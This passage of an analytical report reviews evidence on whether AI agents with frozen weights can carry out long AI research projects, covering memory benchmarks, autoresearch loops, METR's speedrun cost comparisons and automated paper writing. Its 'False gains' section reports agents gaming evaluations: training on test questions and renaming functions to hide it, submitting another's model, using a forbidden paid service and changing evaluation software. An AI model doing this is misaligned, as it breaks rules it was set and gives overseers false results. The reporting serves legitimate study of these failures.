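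Compared with the unrelated cards, the relevant cards improved the first solution of three of the four agents by 2.6 to 5.9 points but made their search less efficient. Sonnet had a worse first solution with the relevant cards and searched much more efficiently. The final results hardly depended on whether the cards were relevant. Sonnet finished 14.7 points higher with the relevant cards than with none, and 14.9 points higher with the unrelated ones. For GPT-5.4 the gains were 5.0 and 4.8. The unrelated cards also came from forecasting problems, so they may have contained advice that works for any series. These results are not evidence that project-specific knowledge improved the final solutions, though each agent was tested on only four problems.

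Qin and colleagues also describe individual runs, chosen for being easy to interpret. On a solar power problem, an agent in Codex had cards with the suggestion to model the repeating cycle first and then the remainder. The agent checked the new data, found that the strongest cycle was about 288 steps long instead of the inherited 96, and adjusted the method. Its first solution had an error of 0.545, compared with 1.406 for an agent with unrelated cards. By the end, the errors were closer, at 0.413 and 0.477.

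In another run, Sonnet had 21 cards and assumed they described its current dataset and the best known kind of model for it. It reused that approach and had a valid solution after 9.2 minutes instead of 21.4, but stopped at an error of 0.588. With 21 unrelated cards, it explored more widely and reached 0.543, and an agent with no memory reached 0.538. Psychologists call this kind of mistake anchoring, in which early information influences later judgements too much.

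Opus 5 made a similar mistake with a lesson about procedure. It missed its first deadline because it had started a large batch of runs before saving any solution. It then wrote itself a rule to submit something valid within about three minutes, before any tuning. On a later problem it followed the rule so cautiously that it submitted only two solutions and scored 0.978, while its fresh counterpart submitted eight and scored 0.998. Other jobs on the same machine also slowed these runs. A person might overreact to a missed deadline too, but would probably relax after a few successes, whereas a written rule stays the same until someone rewrites it.

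The test was also much shorter than ninety days of research. Each problem lasted half an hour, no series had more than five, and the agents had little reason to compact their context. In a small extra test, GPT-5.4 worked on a weather forecast after two, four or six earlier problems. Its first solution was 3.6 to 5.5 points better than a fresh agent's in every case, but after six problems its search efficiency was 31.4 points worse. Each length had only one run, so the drop could be chance. Another test gave GPT-5.6 Sol 15, 30 or 60 minutes per problem in one problem family. With more time, the gains in search efficiency and in the final result shrank, while the gain in the first solution grew. A real project has longer experiments and many more of them, so earlier work could help more or less there than in these tests.

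### Projects with something to find out

A strong model can solve many of these problems from scratch, so memory adds little. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that depend on something the model cannot know in advance. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with misleading conventions. A column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may use up to 15 queries per question, and its score is the share of queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database's layout changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. The other tasks involve a codebase, radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

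Their measure of learning compares a system's average reward with its history, *r*(sf), to its reward when it meets every problem fresh, *r*(sl), as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (*r*(sf) − *r*(sl)) / (*r*(max) − *r*(sl))

A system that scores 0.2 without a history and 0.4 with one, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. The best system in the first results had a gain of at most 25%.

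| Model | How it keeps its history | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Everything in context | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notepad | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Everything in context | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.2 |
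| GPT-5.4 | ACE, a playbook it updates after each problem | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notepad | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems designed to manage memory. The table supports this for notepads and playbooks, but Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, and the difference between Sonnet's two best results is well within the margin of error. They attribute many failures to stale beliefs, which agents formed early and kept despite feedback that their answers were wrong. In the outbreak task, the experts thought learning was possible, but no system learned much, apparently because the agents followed misleading correlations.

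These results are less encouraging for a long project, because each sequence has only tens of problems, few enough for most of the history to stay in context. After its second day, the filter team could not keep most of its history in context and would have to rely on compaction, notes or retrieval. In this test, those methods ranged from about as good as the full history to less than half as good.

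Other tests suggest that even imperfect notes are much better than none. *SCLATE* (2026) ran agents through 30 simulated workdays with ten models, and every form of memory beat no memory for every model. But add-on memory systems scored below the harness's own notes in 11 of 50 comparisons, so a laboratory may gain little from anything more elaborate than good files.

How much memory helps also depends on how the tasks relate to one another. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence in coding, in-depth research and language reasoning. The controlled sequences let an agent reuse earlier partial solutions, evidence or workflows, while the naive ones did not guarantee that earlier work would be useful. The controlled sequences showed more clearly which memory designs helped an agent learn. In the naive ones, the gains were often small, and memory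 sometimes made agents worse. A research project is closer to the controlled kind, since later experiments build on earlier ones. A model that moves between unrelated projects may do better without its earlier notes.

Notes also need maintenance. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) found that gains from repeated rounds of automatic improvement to an agent built on one another only when each round guarded against losing earlier abilities. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) tested agents that store reusable instructions, called skills. The agents learned on 50 tasks and then faced 50 new ones without further learning. Pruning the skill library as it grew made it smaller in all five subject areas, with comparable or better results on the new tasks. A laboratory could apply both methods to its project notes, though this would take computing power and somebody would have to decide which notes were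 still true.

### Records shared among agents

A laboratory with thousands of agents can have them all write to one record, so that agents in one session can learn of failures in earlier ones. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of nine agents that works this way, with three that analyse results and propose experiments and six that run them. The agents share the best program so far, a log of every experiment, a forum, and lists of dead ends with the reason for rejecting each. They criticise proposals on the forum before anyone uses chip time on them. The agents form teams around promising directions without a planner assigning the work, and regroup when progress stalls.

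Gao and colleagues compared this team with a single agent running Karpathy's autoresearch. Both used Sonnet 4.6. The task was to improve the training program of a small language model. Each experiment trained the small model for five minutes on one H100 chip and measured its loss, in bits per byte, on text outside the training data. Both started from the same program, which had a loss of 0.998. The team reached about 0.978 after 34 experiments, and the single agent needed 65 to reach the same loss.

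In a second test, the team and the single agent both started from the team's best program after 50 experiments, with the same file of dead ends. The team accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9777 to 0.9730, though one of the seven only recalibrated the noise level of the starting program. The single agent found no improvements in 100 experiments. It kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and never proposed the change to the order of a normalisation step that gave the team its first success. The file could keep the single agent from repeating failures, but it didn't help the agent think of something new.

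Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. On the language model, agents that worked alone, with no discussion or shared record, reached a loss of 0.9833. The full team reached 0.9777, so agents working alone got almost three-quarters of the improvement. Agents that kept the shared record but could not reorganise their teams did no better than agents working alone. On a biology task about communication between cells, working alone cut the score from 0.924 to 0.435. On a task about drug safety, it cut the score only from 0.867 to 0.853. Sharing a record therefore sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes helps only a little, and Gao and colleagues don't explain when to expect which.

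The team used more tokens than the single agent because its members have to read one another's posts. Gao and colleagues gave both sides the same number of experiments rather than the same number of tokens, which is a fair comparison for a laboratory with plenty of chips for agents but too few for experiments. With 30,000 agents, no agent could read the whole record, so each would need a summary or a way to search it. A shared record can also spread mistakes. Qin and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption in a workspace can affect many later tasks. In a shared log, it could affect every agent at once.

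### Facts, code and practised skill

Code is the easiest part of project knowledge to pass on. On one of the transformer forecasts, Sonnet recognised the structure of the previous problem and reused its whole program, refitting the parts and dropping one that no longer worked. Its first solution had an error of 0.532, lower than the 0.596 of a fresh agent's final solution. Notes can also record facts, such as what "vrf" means or which machines give wrong numbers, and approaches that failed. Someone has to write all of this down, and an agent has to find it and check that it still holds. Current agents do these steps unreliably, but none of the steps obviously requires changing the weights.

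Patel's saxophone example is about skill that comes only with practice. The closest thing to evidence is that agents that had worked on earlier problems were no better than fresh ones at improving a solution once they had it. This is what we'd expect if notes can't pass on practised skill. But people would hardly become better researchers after four half-hour problems either, and the stronger models may have already learned most of the necessary skill in training, as their TasteVal scores suggest.

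To separate the two, an experiment would have to compare an agent that keeps notes with one whose weights change as it works. Most of these benchmarks only compare a frozen model with and without its history. *AhaBench* (2026) removes the record of an earlier episode, or changes the problem, to test whether the agent has drawn a usable rule from that episode or can only follow the example. That is a good test of whether an agent has understood a lesson, but an agent could pass it with the rule stored either in a file or in its weights.

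The closest comparison is in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026). It describes how agents that retrieve records of past attempts often do worse than fine-tuned agents, while fine-tuning often fails to carry over to new kinds of task. Fine-tuning a model to work with retrieved records substantially improved its results on unseen tasks. The gains often held up when the records were imperfect, even when they were the agent's own failed attempts and its weights no longer changed. Using notes well is therefore partly a skill that a developer can train before release. Some of the failures in these tests, such as trusting a card because it seems to describe the same dataset, may become rarer even in models whose weights stay frozen after release.

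## Bounded experiments with a score

An agent with a poor memory of a project should do best on work that depends little on the project's history. The clearest example is a bounded experiment, which is a research task with a stated goal, a limited budget and a result that someone can check. If a program can compute the result as a single number, an agent can make a change, look at the number and try again hundreds of times without supervision.

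### The autoresearch loop

The simplest version is autoresearch (Karpathy, 2026), in which a person writes instructions and an agent edits a training script, keeping only the changes that improve the score after a five-minute training run. According to the software blog techntrek (2026), the agent can edit only one file, which contains the network's design and the training settings. It can't install software, change how the data loads or edit the program that computes the score. The score is a loss in bits per byte rather than per token, so it stays comparable when the agent changes the model's vocabulary. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

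The loop needs little memory because the training script already contains every change that worked. A new session can open the script, read the best score and carry on, but the script doesn't list the failures. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, so about 34 in 35 experiments failed. But a list of all 700 takes up only 28,000 tokens at 40 tokens a line, and an agent without the list loses just five minutes each time it repeats a failure.

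Together, the 20 changes made training 11% faster on a larger but still fairly small model. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that he had not found these changes when he tuned the code by hand, and that they were real but not yet novel research. Most adjusted constants, and some only changed the random seed, so their gains were luck.

A fuller record of failures may still help. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Arbor, a system that arranges its experiments in a tree so that each new proposal can draw on the results of earlier branches. Its best candidates often appeared in the middle of a run or later, but this is weak evidence, since any search that builds on its own best result tends to peak late. Stronger evidence comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web,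 where Arbor reached its final design only after several failed versions showed that it needed more detailed checks and was considering too few candidate answers.

### Two years of human records

An improvement made by an agent is easier to judge if we know how much work similar improvements took people. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a rare record of that work. Contestants train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss on web text, using eight H100 chips, as fast as they can. In April 2026, METR (2026) classified all 77 records set since May 2024. By then, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

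Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a new software library or adapting a published method, made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas multiplied that speed-up by only about 1.5. The best known of them is Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns training errors into changes to the weights). It came out of the speedrun, and developers later used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, compared with a third of the later records. People seem to have had to invent more as they ran out of methods to borrow.

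Four of the records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR judged none of the four to be deep, but they looked similar to a random sample of recent human records. Nobody has said how much computing power the systems used, how often they failed or how closely people directed them. One of the systems, Station, found a bug that people had missed for months, in which compiled code ignored a setting.

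### What an agent's budget buys

In July, METR (2026) proposed a way to compare agents with people on cost. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget with which the agent and a person would each make the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets, and the person is better value at larger ones. The agent's budget covers the chips it uses for experiments as well as the cost of running it.

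METR first estimated what people's improvements cost. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total and cut the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A language model estimated the effort behind the other records, and METR corrected its estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. The final estimate was about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This is probably too low, because it leaves out earlier research that contributors drew on and much of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas.

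METR then started agents from record 78, when training took 85.56 seconds, and gave each run a budget of up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, as much as one or two typical human contributions. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far done little to speed up progress on this problem, though it did not test people working with agents.

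The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's harness was probably wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A better one would reach the same improvements for less money, but METR doubts it would find many more. Human contributors had far less computing power. The two METR interviewed had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas.

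Newer models do better. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models on a related contest to improve the optimiser, with eight H200 chips per run, for up to about eight days. The best run by Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap the company uses as its yardstick, compared with 53.6% for Opus 5 and 39.4% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score, where lower is better, improved from 3,010 after 24 hours to 2,726 at the end, so a strong frozen model can make progress on this kind of problem for more than a week.

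On Anthropic's own training-code task, its models' average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. According to Prime Intellect, the task is to optimise a model on a machine with ordinary processors instead of AI chips. The rise indicates how much the models improved in a year, but the size of the speed-up is less informative because it depends on how slow the original program was. People made NanoGPT training 31 times faster, mostly with shallow or borrowed changes, and an agent that started from the result found another 1.5%. An agent that started from the original 45-minute program could have reported a far larger speed-up with no more skill.

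Anthropic has also applied the approach to safety research. In April 2026 it presented an automated researcher for weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The problem suits this kind of search because it has a natural score, the share of the performance lost, compared with training on correct labels, that a method recovers. In August Anthropic presented automated alignment researchers. It attached caveats to the comparison with people in both cases, and METR's table shows how much such a comparison can depend on the human baseline.

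### Training a useful model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) tests agents on post-training, which turns a model that only predicts text into a useful assistant and is a larger part of AI research than optimising a program. An agent gets one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks, an H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. It receives no starter code or training data, and must submit a trained model that scores as high as possible on the benchmark.

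The best agent, Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had post-trained. Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without training them, raised their average to 18.1%.

Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Google model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. But the agent only had to do well on this one test, while Google was training a general assistant. The agent also repeatedly trained on the test's questions, which were stored online under the name "train". Rank and colleagues give a run the base model's score when a judging model detects this, but they acknowledge that the judge can miss cases, so the 89% may be inflated.

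The gap has since narrowed. For one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol's version, compared with 44.8% for the developer's. The agent's version scored higher on function calling (93.5% vs. 84.0%) but much lower on creative writing (13.6% vs. 49.2%).

*Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares 11 agents with programs and models that people built, on the same hardware. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, four agents beat the human-built reference. In post-training, none did, but Opus 5.5's score of 0.533 was too close to the reference's 0.539 to tell which was better. When the task was to write software that serves a model to users, only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol earned more per chip-hour than SGLang, a widely used program for this, and six of the 11 agents scored zero.

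Agents can also improve on published methods. In *Scientist World* (2026), agents started from the reproduced method of a research paper and beat the paper's result in 84% of attempts. When they had to design a method without seeing any code, they beat it in 74%. The test covered only ten problems, chosen because they need little computing power, and a single paper's result may be far from the best known result.

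### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, both of METR, compare research to picking apples from a tree. A robot is cheap and fast but reaches only the low branches, while a person can reach the whole tree. In the equation, λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are the money spent on people and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which each finds the apples it can reach:

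apples remaining = λ·e^(−*r*_H·*x*_H − *r*_A·*x*_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−*r*_H·*x*_H)

The first term counts low apples, which both can pick. The second counts high apples, which only people can.

Suppose a training program has 100 possible improvements left, 60 of them shallow enough for an agent to find. For each $1,000 spent, a person finds about 1% of the remaining improvements, and an agent finds about 10% of the remaining shallow ones. The table shows how many improvements each finds alone.

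| Spent | Agent alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 38 | 10 |
| $50,000 | 60 | 39 |
| $92,000 | 60 | 60 |
| $200,000 | 60 | 86 |

The agent is far ahead at first, but its score stops rising at 60 and it loses its lead at about $92,000 of spending, which is its expenditure horizon in this example. Running it a second time would add almost nothing, so two agents are not equivalent to two people.

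The laboratory does best by spending the first $26,000 on the agent and the remaining $74,000 on people, because after $26,000 another dollar finds more improvements if it goes to a person. By that point the agent has found about 56 improvements, which would have cost $81,000 with people alone. The money spent on people raises the total to 79, compared with 63 if the whole $100,000 had gone to people.

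The $26,000 therefore saves $55,000 once. After that, people find 1% of the remaining improvements per $1,000, as before. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, each new generation of agents speeds up progress only briefly. The gain can be large, and if new models arrive every few months, the separate gains may look like smooth growth. Economists usually assume instead that AI either makes researchers more productive or replaces them, and both assumptions imply a lasting increase in the pace of research.

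The process could sustain itself if the improvements found by one generation of agents let the next generation find harder ones. Suppose one generation can find 10 more improvements than the last. If using those 10 puts another 12 within the next generation's reach, and those 12 put another 14.4 within reach, progress accelerates. If the 10 lead to only 8 more, those 8 to 6.4, and the gains keep shrinking at that rate, the total never passes 50. The outcome depends on how many shallow improvements lie just beyond the current agents' reach, which nobody has measured.

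The model leaves out some ways people and agents work together. For example, a human discovery may create new shallow improvements for agents to find, and agents can speed up people's work. It also treats progress as depending only on thought, not on computing power. Cunningham and Shetty present the model as a simple first version, and they estimate that the reach of agents in March 2026 was between about a week and about a month of professional work.

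*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that raised the accuracy of an image-recognition network by 27 percentage points. Its first accepted idea provided about four-fifths of the gain, and later ideas added less and less until progress nearly stopped. Progress resumed once the agent could search the research literature. So a frozen model can achieve more without any change to its weights, in this case by borrowing more of other people's ideas. There is less evidence that agents invent their own ideas. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found that no more than one in 30 submissions from any model before GPT-5.6 Sol made even a structural change to a known method.

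### False gains

Goodhart's law applies here too, since an agent can raise its score without making a better model. Rank and colleagues found 23 cases in which agents had trained on test questions or otherwise broken the rules. Opus 4.6, the best agent, was responsible for 12 of them in 84 runs. It copied test questions into its training data and in one case renamed the functions in them, which made the copying harder to detect. Another agent submitted the developer's finished model as its own work.

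One of the violations looks like a failure of memory. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. After hours of failed training, it used the service for this anyway, without mentioning the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of its context. Even a ten-hour task can therefore be long enough for a frozen model to lose important information, and a harness that repeats the rules would be an easy remedy.

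Newer models still do this. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined six runs by Fable 5. The best run scored 54.3% on a coding test, compared with 32.0% for Opus 4.6, but in some runs Fable 5 used training data that contained test questions or changed the official evaluation software.

A designer can prevent some of this. After agents tried to cheat on earlier versions, METR kept the timer and the scoring program in files that the agents could not edit. The agents still found tricks within the rules, such as stopping training as soon as the loss first reached the target. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to adopt, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

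Chance is a simpler problem. If identical runs give slightly different scores, an agent that tries 700 changes and keeps every apparent gain will keep some that are due to chance. METR prompted its agents to confirm promising results with eight runs, then reran every claimed improvement more than 40 times. Repeating runs this often is easy when each takes less than two minutes, but very expensive when each takes days.

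An agent can also appear to discover something it remembers. When METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements and named some that people had found after that record. METR discarded those runs and started new ones from record 78. None of the models could name any later record.

### Gains at larger scale

The other doubt is that a change that helps a small model in a five-minute run may not help a model a thousand times larger. Muon did carry over from the speedrun to large models, but it was a human invention and one of the deepest ideas in the contest. METR doesn't expect tricks specific to small models to carry over, and cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations that help more as models grow. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling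 with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. Prime Intellect, which paid for the longest public runs, is not strongly convinced that methods from such contests would scale or that anyone would use them in real training.

Direct tests of agents' ideas have covered only modest increases in scale. Karpathy's 20 changes improved a larger but still small model. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) reports that ideas from short searches improved a model in a longer training run. Some of the ideas worked against each other when combined, and the search that chose the final design did not test each idea's contribution separately. Nobody has published a controlled test of whether improvements that agents find on small models carry over to frontier training runs. A laboratory can partly address this problem by testing a few of the best ideas at each larger size, but those tests use the computing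 power it hoped to save.

### How much of AI research has a score

METR and Cunningham and Shetty both describe which parts of AI research suit this kind of search, but neither estimates what percentage does. METR expects some improvements to take little compute to check in post-training, in the efficiency of running finished models, and in elicitation, which means getting better answers from a fixed model by changing its prompts or harness. It thinks laboratories can also test some pre-training ideas with little compute by using small models. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at elicitation but find pre-training hard, because learning whether a change works at scale requires a long and expensive run. They call their diagrams of this heuristic.

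The closest published figure for the share of research that can be scored is Anthropic's 26%, but that measures how much of its research and development Claude leads, which may include tasks with clear instructions and no score. The share that can be scored could be large if most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, as Favaro and Clark say. Much of that work ends in a test that passes or fails, although someone still has to notice what broke and decide which fault matters.

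In the filter team's project, an agent could try hundreds of filters on small models overnight and keep the one that scored best. It could not tell from the score whether that filter would still help in the laboratory's next large model. METR notes that a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows how well a new pre-training method works at that scale.

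## Whether long projects break down into short ones

The decomposition claim is that a project of months is a chain of tasks that each take hours, so a frozen model that does short tasks reliably can do the whole project if good records carry the results forward. For example, if an agent can search for better filters overnight, the filter team could have it run a new search every night, and ninety such nights might seem to add up to a project.

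Opponents think the hard part of a long project is the work between the short tasks. Someone has to change the question when results make the old one pointless, abandon a line of work that isn't producing results, or notice in the third month that an assumption from the first week was wrong. Nobody can list these steps at the start, because nobody knows yet that they will be needed.

Research includes some long projects that clearly break down into short ones and others that don't. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier fixes.

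### One research project, step by step

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agents' work.

One question was how to design an alarm for TabPFN, a network that reads a table of labelled examples in its context and predicts the labels of new rows. Its accuracy can drop without warning if the new rows come from a different population. The alarm had to go off when accuracy dropped, stay quiet when the data changed harmlessly, and work without the correct labels for the new rows. It also had to exploit something specific to networks of this type.

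| Step | Could a newcomer do it from a written brief? | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Read up on existing alarms | Yes | Its literature review impressed the authors |
| Think of signals inside the network that might reveal a drop in accuracy | Yes | Proposed ideas close to the authors' own first ones |
| Build and run the tests | Yes | Ran them, and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing |
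| Check a surprising result | Yes | Found the statistical error behind a result that seemed to reverse its conclusion |
| Decide when a failed test is reason enough to drop an idea | Partly | Dropped all six of its ideas within fourteen hours |
| Decide what the failures mean | No | Concluded that no alarm of this kind could work |
| Go back and start again | No | Never did, despite ten rounds of critical reviews |
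| Write the paper | Yes | Wrote it, but went over the page limit |

The middle column is a judgement, and Kirgis and colleagues did not sort the steps this way. A brief can contain any decision that somebody has already made. Anyone who has read the agent's paper could now write "test each idea on several real datasets before you drop it", and a newcomer with that instruction would probably do better. But only someone who has followed the project would see that it needs the instruction. The decomposition claim can still hold in this case if a coordinator writes new briefs as the results come in. The question is then whether a frozen model can do the coordinator's job, which a frozen model had in this experiment.

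### Why the authors rejected both papers

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for chips, and full web access. The main agent could hand work to subagents and keep a research log. It could also get reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by 24 hours, and ask for a more readable draft.

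The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every fault in their environment, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The second question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a model's personality traits by changing its weights. There too, the author thought the agent's first hypotheses were reasonable, and he was interested in one minor finding, that training a model only on the style of a misbehaving model did not make it misbehave more widely.

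The graders still rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, called concluding from a few failed signals that none could work "a huge leap". The agent had also proposed an alarm that ignored the network's internals, which Nguyen thought was nearly a copy of existing methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen agreed, from his own experience, that the internal signals the agent had tested don't work. The agent got the right answers from the individual tests but drew the wrong conclusion from them, as opponents of the decomposition claim would predict.

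The other agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours, it had some basic positive results from one and ignored the other two. Its reviewer, David Africa, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made. For example, it noted that a null result for six hand-designed statistics did not prove there was nothing to find. The two agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

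Part of this looks like a failure of memory, because the agents acknowledged rules about page limits and exploration early on and later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues blame compaction. But the software bug they describe provides a rough test of how much memory mattered. It reset the agent's session fourteen times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other, losing accumulated context each time, and the two papers were about equally poor. Both agents had also dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, before they had much context to lose.

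Poor judgement explains more, and a model can in principle acquire judgement in training. Opus 4.8 had nearly matched the best human experts in TasteVal. The difference is probably that TasteVal gives the model a score to aim at, whereas here the agent had to decide what counted as a good result. Kirgis's coauthors disagree about what went wrong. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they stuck to a belief they had formed early.

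To test whether the harness was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, Codex. They gave it the same budgets and added a loop that sent the paper to a reviewing model and restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. By contrast with the earlier run, this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It improved on the first agent by finding a real dataset whose population had changed. The loop also fixed the early stopping, but the agent's experiments, like the first agent's, were too small to support a conclusion, and its paper contributed nothing new and reported a negative finding.

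The evidence is still thin. It covers two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. There was no human control, and a capable researcher new to the topic might well have had a paper rejected after six days too, since the original authors spent months on theirs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left time and money unused and that the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments. That is a good reason to think more time would not have helped these agents, but it doesn't show how a person would have done. Stronger models may also do better. Because Anthropic limits Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, the team could not test that model, but they planned follow-ups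 with newer ones.

### A workshop paper and a climbing score

In one well-known case, an AI system took a paper through peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, The AI Scientist, which is built on the claim that long projects break down into short ones. It proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, runs the experiments and records the results in a journal. It then writes the paper from the journal, section by section, and reviews it.

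With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the AI's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, an average above the acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it had the team not withdrawn it as planned. The other two scored below the threshold.

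The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and it was looking for interesting negative results, which the successful paper reported. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Peer review is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers.

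People also did some of the work between the tasks. At each stage, the team picked the most promising outputs by hand, checking whether the idea suited the workshop and whether the code implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this selection the system would have written the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. But a laboratory using the results would still need someone to find the good ones.

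The claim that long projects break down into short ones has more support where each step ends in a measurement. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 36 tasks, such as speeding up code or training a small model, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Each task starts from a program that works but is far from optimal, and a hidden test scores the result. The strongest predictor of success was how long a model kept measuring and editing, rather than how good its first attempt was. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 cut a program's running time from about 750 milliseconds to 18 in 44 rounds over 40 minutes, compared with 100 milliseconds for the human reference solution.

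Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 0.68, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50. GPT-5.4 scored 0.36, largely because it tended to submit after little exploration, while some other models used up the whole time limit without submitting anything. Better instructions can fix some of this. On a subset of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in a lightweight harness and 0.64 in one with instructions not to submit at the first success. A frozen model can therefore complete a chain of dozens of steps if it gets a score at every step that shows whether to go on. Neither the prompt nor the loop in the GPT-5.6 Sol run could provide such a score for an open research question.

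### How errors compound along a chain

If a project has 100 tasks and one undetected error spoils the result, an agent that gets each task right 95% of the time has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of finishing without an error. At 99% per task the chance rises to 37%, and at 99.9% to 90%. So an agent that seems very reliable on short tasks can still fail almost every time on a long chain of them.

Checking changes this a great deal. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is right and *c* the share of errors that a check catches, and let the agent redo the task whenever the check finds an error. If the check never rejects correct work and each new attempt is independent of the last, the chance that an accepted result is right is

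*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

| Share of errors the check catches | Chance that one accepted result is right | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 7% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 59% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 95% |

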